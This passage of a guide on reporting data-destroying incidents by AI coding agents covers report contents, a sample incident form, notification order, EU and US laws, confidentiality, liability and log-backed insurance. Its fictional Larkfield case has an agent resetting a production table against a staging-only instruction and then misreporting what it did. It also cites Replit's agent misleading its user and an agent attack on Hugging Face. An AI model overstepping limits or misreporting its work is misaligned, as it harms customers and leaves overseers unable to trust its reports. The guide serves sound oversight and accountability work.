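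Some preparation has to happen before any incident. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. A deployer can make an agent's identity traceable simply by giving it its own account. The hosting company's log then shows which requests came from the agent, so the investigator does not have to identify them by matching timestamps.

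### What to put in the report and what to keep back

Ezell and colleagues distinguish information that every report should include from information that a company should keep and show to investigators on request. They group both kinds under three headings.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and session identifiers |
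| System | Exact model and system version, a link to the public system card, and settings such as temperature (how much the model's output varies) | Training documentation, the change log for each version, and access for reruns |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, what it gives access to, and whether it needs a key | Each call and result, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

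The vendor holds most of the retained system information, which is one reason to tell it early. The deployer usually holds the details of access, because it supplied the credentials. If a tool has public documentation, Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. The dispute over Railway's tokens shows why this is useful, because it depended on what Crane could have read when creating one.

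In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, such as a vague task. The model's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps help identify all three categories of cause, so a deployer with limited storage should keep those longest.

### A one-page form

The form below describes an incident at Larkfield, a fictional company that sells appointment software to veterinary clinics. The last column gives the widest group that should see each entry.

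| Field | Entry | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | An agent fixing a slow search in staging reset the production appointments table on 12 October 2026 | Public |
| Involvement | Direct action | Public |
| Harm | 31 clinics could not book for 106 minutes; 212 appointments lost, of which staff re-entered 187 from confirmation emails | Public |
| Timeline (UTC) | 14:02 task starts; 14:19 table reset; 14:21 alarm; 14:26 developer stops the agent; 16:05 service returns from the 13:00 backup | Public |
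| Agent | Model M 4.1 in harness H 2.8.0, with a Postgres client | Public |
| Permission settings | Shell commands ran without approval; no deny rules | Public |
| Access | Production administrator password, which a developer had left in the terminal that morning | Public, without the password or server address |
| Instructions in the prompt | "Work only on staging", still present at 14:19 | Public, without customer details |
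| Harmful command | A reset script, which used the address stored in the terminal | Public, with addresses replaced by labels |
| Agent's own account | "Staging table rebuilt"; the database log shows production | Public |
| Contributing factors | Production address in the terminal; a password that could drop tables; no approval step; six hours between backups | Public |
| Unknown | Why the agent reset the table instead of repairing its index | Public |
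| Repairs | Remove production passwords from laptops by 16 October (head of operations); a test connection must then fail | Public, with job titles only |
| Usage | 412 agent sessions in the previous 30 days; 1 incident and 3 near misses | Public |
| Notices sent | Host 14:30; clinics 14:50; vendor and data protection authority 13 October | Public |
| Evidence held | Session file and hash, database log and terminal settings, which the security lead keeps for two years | Investigators only |

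The entry on instructions records that the prohibition was already in the prompt when the agent ran the script, so repeating it in a project file would probably change little. Larkfield can use the usage entry to calculate an incident rate for its own systems, and anyone who collects such forms can use it to make fair comparisons.

A near-miss report needs only the summary, the agent's access, the command, what stopped it and the evidence. A form that takes an hour to complete will discourage reports of events that harmed nobody.

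Redacting an incident report can hide the cause of the failure. If Larkfield replaced both server addresses with "[removed]", a reader could not tell that the agent had confused one with the other. Consistent labels such as SERVER-A and SERVER-B would hide the addresses but still show the mistake. Under California's law on advanced AI models, a company that redacts a safety document it is required to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years (AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53*, 2025). Deployers could do the same with their incident reports.

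### Whom to tell, and in what order

A deployer should tell the hosting company first, because the host may hold copies of the data that the deployer cannot see and that will expire. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes, but through posts on X, and the repair, which took half an hour, began about two days later. Deployers should find out their host's emergency contact and what their support plan covers before an incident.

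Customers should hear about an incident as soon as they can act on the news, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The first notice can be four sentences covering what is missing, since when, what to do in the meantime, and when the next update will come. For example, a rental company that hears on Friday evening that its bookings are gone can print its confirmation emails before renters arrive on Saturday.

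The agent's vendor should hear about the incident within a day. If there are two vendors, as with Cursor and Anthropic, both should hear, because either may hold logs that the other lacks. The message should include the session or conversation identifier to help the support team find the matching logs. Ezell and colleagues say OpenAI can do this.

A deployer can wait, perhaps for a month, until it has checked its facts before reporting to an incident database. The Kiro entry in the AI Incident Database has buttons for submitting new reports and responses, so a company can add its own postmortem alongside the press coverage. Without a postmortem, the entry will usually lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to analyze the causes.

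Regulators set their own deadlines, some very short. The AI Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and a full one later, and the laws in California and New York allow amended reports. A deployer can likewise send every recipient the known facts within 24 hours and the finished form when the investigation ends.

### Which laws cover a deleted database

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. None of the AI laws in the table is likely to cover an ordinary deletion, where an agent wipes a company's production database, nobody is hurt, and the host restores the data two days later. Three older EU laws on digital services and personal data may cover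 it.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Ordinary deletion covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Almost never |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Only if the harm is serious |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
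| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| DORA (EU finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Yes, if major |
| NIS2 (EU essential services) | Mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Yes, if significant |
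| GDPR (EU personal data) | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours | Often, if the database held personal data |

#### The AI Act

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, a category based largely on a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Writing software is not on the list. The provider must report incidents. This is normally the company that sells the system, but an organisation that builds a system for its own use also counts as a provider under the definitions as amended this summer, which are set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

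The incident must also be serious. The Act's definition includes "serious harm to property or the environment" and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on these terms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the seriousness of harm to property under this guidance depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. The loss of a database that the host restores in two days would be less likely to qualify because the damage is temporary, and the Act does not specify whether data counts as property.

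The deadlines in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for systems classified as high-risk because of their listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Article 73 depends on that classification, so it probably has little practical effect on those systems before then.

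Under the draft guidance, if a deployer of a high-risk system reports an incident to the provider and gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind most coding agents, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office could learn of a catastrophic deletion this way, but only if the deployer tells the vendor.

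#### The American state laws

Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds require actual death or injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. For property, catastrophic means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits something like a cyberattack or theft without supervision, or evades control. California counts intangible property, so lost data could qualify in principle, but PocketOS's losses would have had to be many times the company's probable value.

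The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, is one in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Replit's agent doesn't fit this description because it misled its user, not its developer, about a rollback. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face attack meets every part of the test.

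The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and California laws both let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but few deployers will ever have one to report.

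#### Finance, essential services and personal data

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Firms judge whether an incident is major by criteria such as the number of clients affected, the length of the interruption and the loss of data, regardless of its cause. A bank whose coding agent deletes a payments database and stops transfers for an afternoon would probably have to report the incident.

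NIS2, a directive that each member state puts into national law, works similarly. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The directive also defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily, which the AI laws do not.

Data protection law applies most widely. The GDPR counts accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, even if no outsider saw the data. Deleting a table of customers' names and bookings qualifies, and the organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a deployer should check which rules are in force when an incident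 occurs.

All three laws predate the widespread use of coding agents. A deployer reporting under them should state the agent's involvement even if the form has no field for it. Otherwise the regulator will record only a database failure and will be unable to count the failures that agents caused.

#### The OECD definition and the Paris Call

The OECD's definition of an AI incident creates no duty to report, but it is the broadest of the definitions here. It covers the use or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or "harm to property, communities or the environment". It sets no minimum severity. If data counts as property, a deletion by an agent is an incident even if only one record is lost, and a deployer can use the definition for its own incident register without debating how severe an event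 must be.

The OECD's incident monitor classed the Kiro outage as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure, according to a model-written explanation. Under the AI Act, the disruption would also have to be serious and irreversible, and losing a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours did not meet either condition.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and that Google and Meta did not sign it. Such alerts could help deployers if, for example, a new harness version began deleting home directories, but nothing so far obliges signatories to treat that as a serious incident.

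### Mandatory or voluntary

When reporting is voluntary, a company that reports an incident draws scrutiny that its competitors avoid by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena make this point about OpenAI, which published a summary of the Hugging Face attack and then faced public questions about what it had left out. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage.

A company can meet a legal duty to report without explaining the incident. The California and New York reporting channels require little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger reporting, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company benefits from assessing less. The same could happen with agents if deployers had to report every unauthorised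 command they detected, because the easiest way to comply would be to switch off the detection.

It is sensible to require companies to report large or permanent losses that affect outsiders, because such losses are hard to miss, and to leave reports of near misses voluntary. Arnold and Llerena would also have AI developers report unexpected behaviour and safety failures before any harm occurs. That is reasonable for a handful of laboratories with dedicated staff, but would be a heavy burden for a five-person company that uses an agent to maintain its website.

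### Named or confidential

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They remove the name and other identifying details before the report enters a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

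Only part of this applies to coding agents. A regulator can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, but no agency can promise a software company that it won't lose customers or be sued, which is mostly what it fears. Confidentiality therefore matters more to a deployer than immunity, but it is also harder to provide. A report about a car rental platform that lost three months of bookings identifies the company even without the company's name. The body that collects such reports would need to wait to publish some of them until it had several similar ones.

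Confidential reports also lack the public scrutiny that named reports bring. Because Crane named Railway in public, Railway had to reply, outsiders could compare the two accounts, and the company changed its deletion rules within a week. An anonymous report of the same event might have become one line in an annual table. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated.

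A named report suits an incident in which customers lost data. They already know which company lost it, so naming the company does it less harm, and the report helps other deployers more. A confidential report suits an incident in which a gate stopped the command, because the public loses little from the secrecy and people may be unwilling to report without it.

### Openness and liability

A frank postmortem can become evidence in a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from reporting incidents fully, and that confidentiality agreements may prevent them from sharing logs.

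The European Commission says that filing a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In California and New York, incident reports filed with the state are exempt from public records requests. But these protections cover the regulator's files, and a customer who sues may still be able to demand the company's internal documents.

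The deployer can lower its legal risk by wording the report carefully. An engineer can write "The password allowed the agent to drop tables", which the logs would show anyway, but has no need to draw a legal conclusion such as "We negligently left the password exposed". Blameless language, which Allspaw recommends because it gets people to talk, also helps here. A lawyer should review the public version within a set time, perhaps five working days, and the review should not delay the first notice to customers.

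A company that destroys or withholds logs after a customer threatens to sue may end up worse off than one with an embarrassing report.

### Should vendors publish totals?

Vendors could let others calculate incident rates by publishing the number of sessions each quarter and the number of confirmed destructive actions, broken down by severity, product version and permission mode. If hard-to-reverse damage occurred at the rate Tang and colleagues found in published session logs, about one session in 1,900, a vendor with 10 million sessions a month would have about 5,000 such incidents a month. Those logs are not a representative sample, and the real rate could be far lower, but no one could tell from the public record.

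The main objection to reporting totals is that a vendor that misses most of its agents' destructive actions appears safer than one that searches for them thoroughly. Vendors also cannot detect every destructive action, because some customers forbid them to store sessions and some damage becomes apparent only after the session ends.

Publishing the detection method with the total would partly solve this problem. Each vendor could have people read a random sample of sessions, say 10,000 a quarter from customers who consent, and report what they found. At a rate of one serious episode in 1,900 sessions, the sample would contain about five, enough to estimate a rough rate without relying on complaints. If the rate were one in a million, the sample would probably contain none, and the vendor could conclude only that the rate was below about one in 3,300.

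### Insurance tied to verifiable logs

A deployer that loses data to an agent can recover little from the vendor. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer paying $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, however much the lost database was worth. The vendor may also hold the evidence.

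Hua and colleagues propose that the company offering the agent back specific promises with money:

1. The company writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "no destructive action without permission", and deposits funds. A public blockchain stores a fingerprint of the rule and the size of the payout, so the company cannot quietly change either.
2. During a session, software in the harness records every tool call, approval and result. After each record it signs a fingerprint of the whole log so far and sends it to the user.
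3. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. The company has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or does not match the fingerprints, the user wins.
5. Otherwise the verifier runs the rule on the log. The user receives the payout and the bond back, or loses the bond to the company.

The fourth step is the most valuable part, because it makes losing or editing the log expensive for the party that holds it.

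On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many misses happened because authorisation appeared only in ordinary conversation, where a program could not reliably find it. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness to record authorisations as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate went from 6.7% to 7.4%.

Those error rates are too high for automatic payouts across all sessions. If 10 sessions in 10,000 contained a violation, the improved system would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 740 others. So a user who has seen damage has to start the claim, and the bond discourages speculative claims.

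The design has other gaps that matter for deletions. It assumes the harness's records are truthful, and it covers only rules that a program can check. It also logs tool calls rather than their effects, so in the 48,000-file case the log would have contained only the start of one script. The payout is a fixed sum that may be unrelated to the size of the loss. It is better seen as a penalty that gives vendors a reason to keep good records than as a replacement for a backup. Deployers can get some of the benefit now by asking for structured approval records and signed logs before they sign a contract.

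### A minimum set of norms

- Write a report whenever a listed trigger occurs, without waiting to learn the cause, because the people with the most to lose will otherwise decide what counts.
- Include near misses that only luck kept from becoming losses, because they reveal the same weak permissions at no cost to customers.
- Save the session file, settings and versions before repairing anything or questioning the agent, because each of those steps can change the evidence.
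- Give every agent its own account, because a shared token leaves investigators guessing who sent the request.
- Contact the host at once and customers as soon as they can act, because copies expire and customers can limit their own losses.
- Tell the vendor within a day, because only the vendor can change the model or the harness for everyone else.
- Record the agent's statements separately from what independent logs show, because the two may conflict.
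- Say what is unknown and what has been redacted, because readers otherwise take a gap for a finding.
- Report the number of agent sessions along with the number of incidents, because a count alone cannot show whether agents are becoming safer.
- Give each repair an owner, a date and a test, because an untested repair may fail as quietly as GitLab's backups did.
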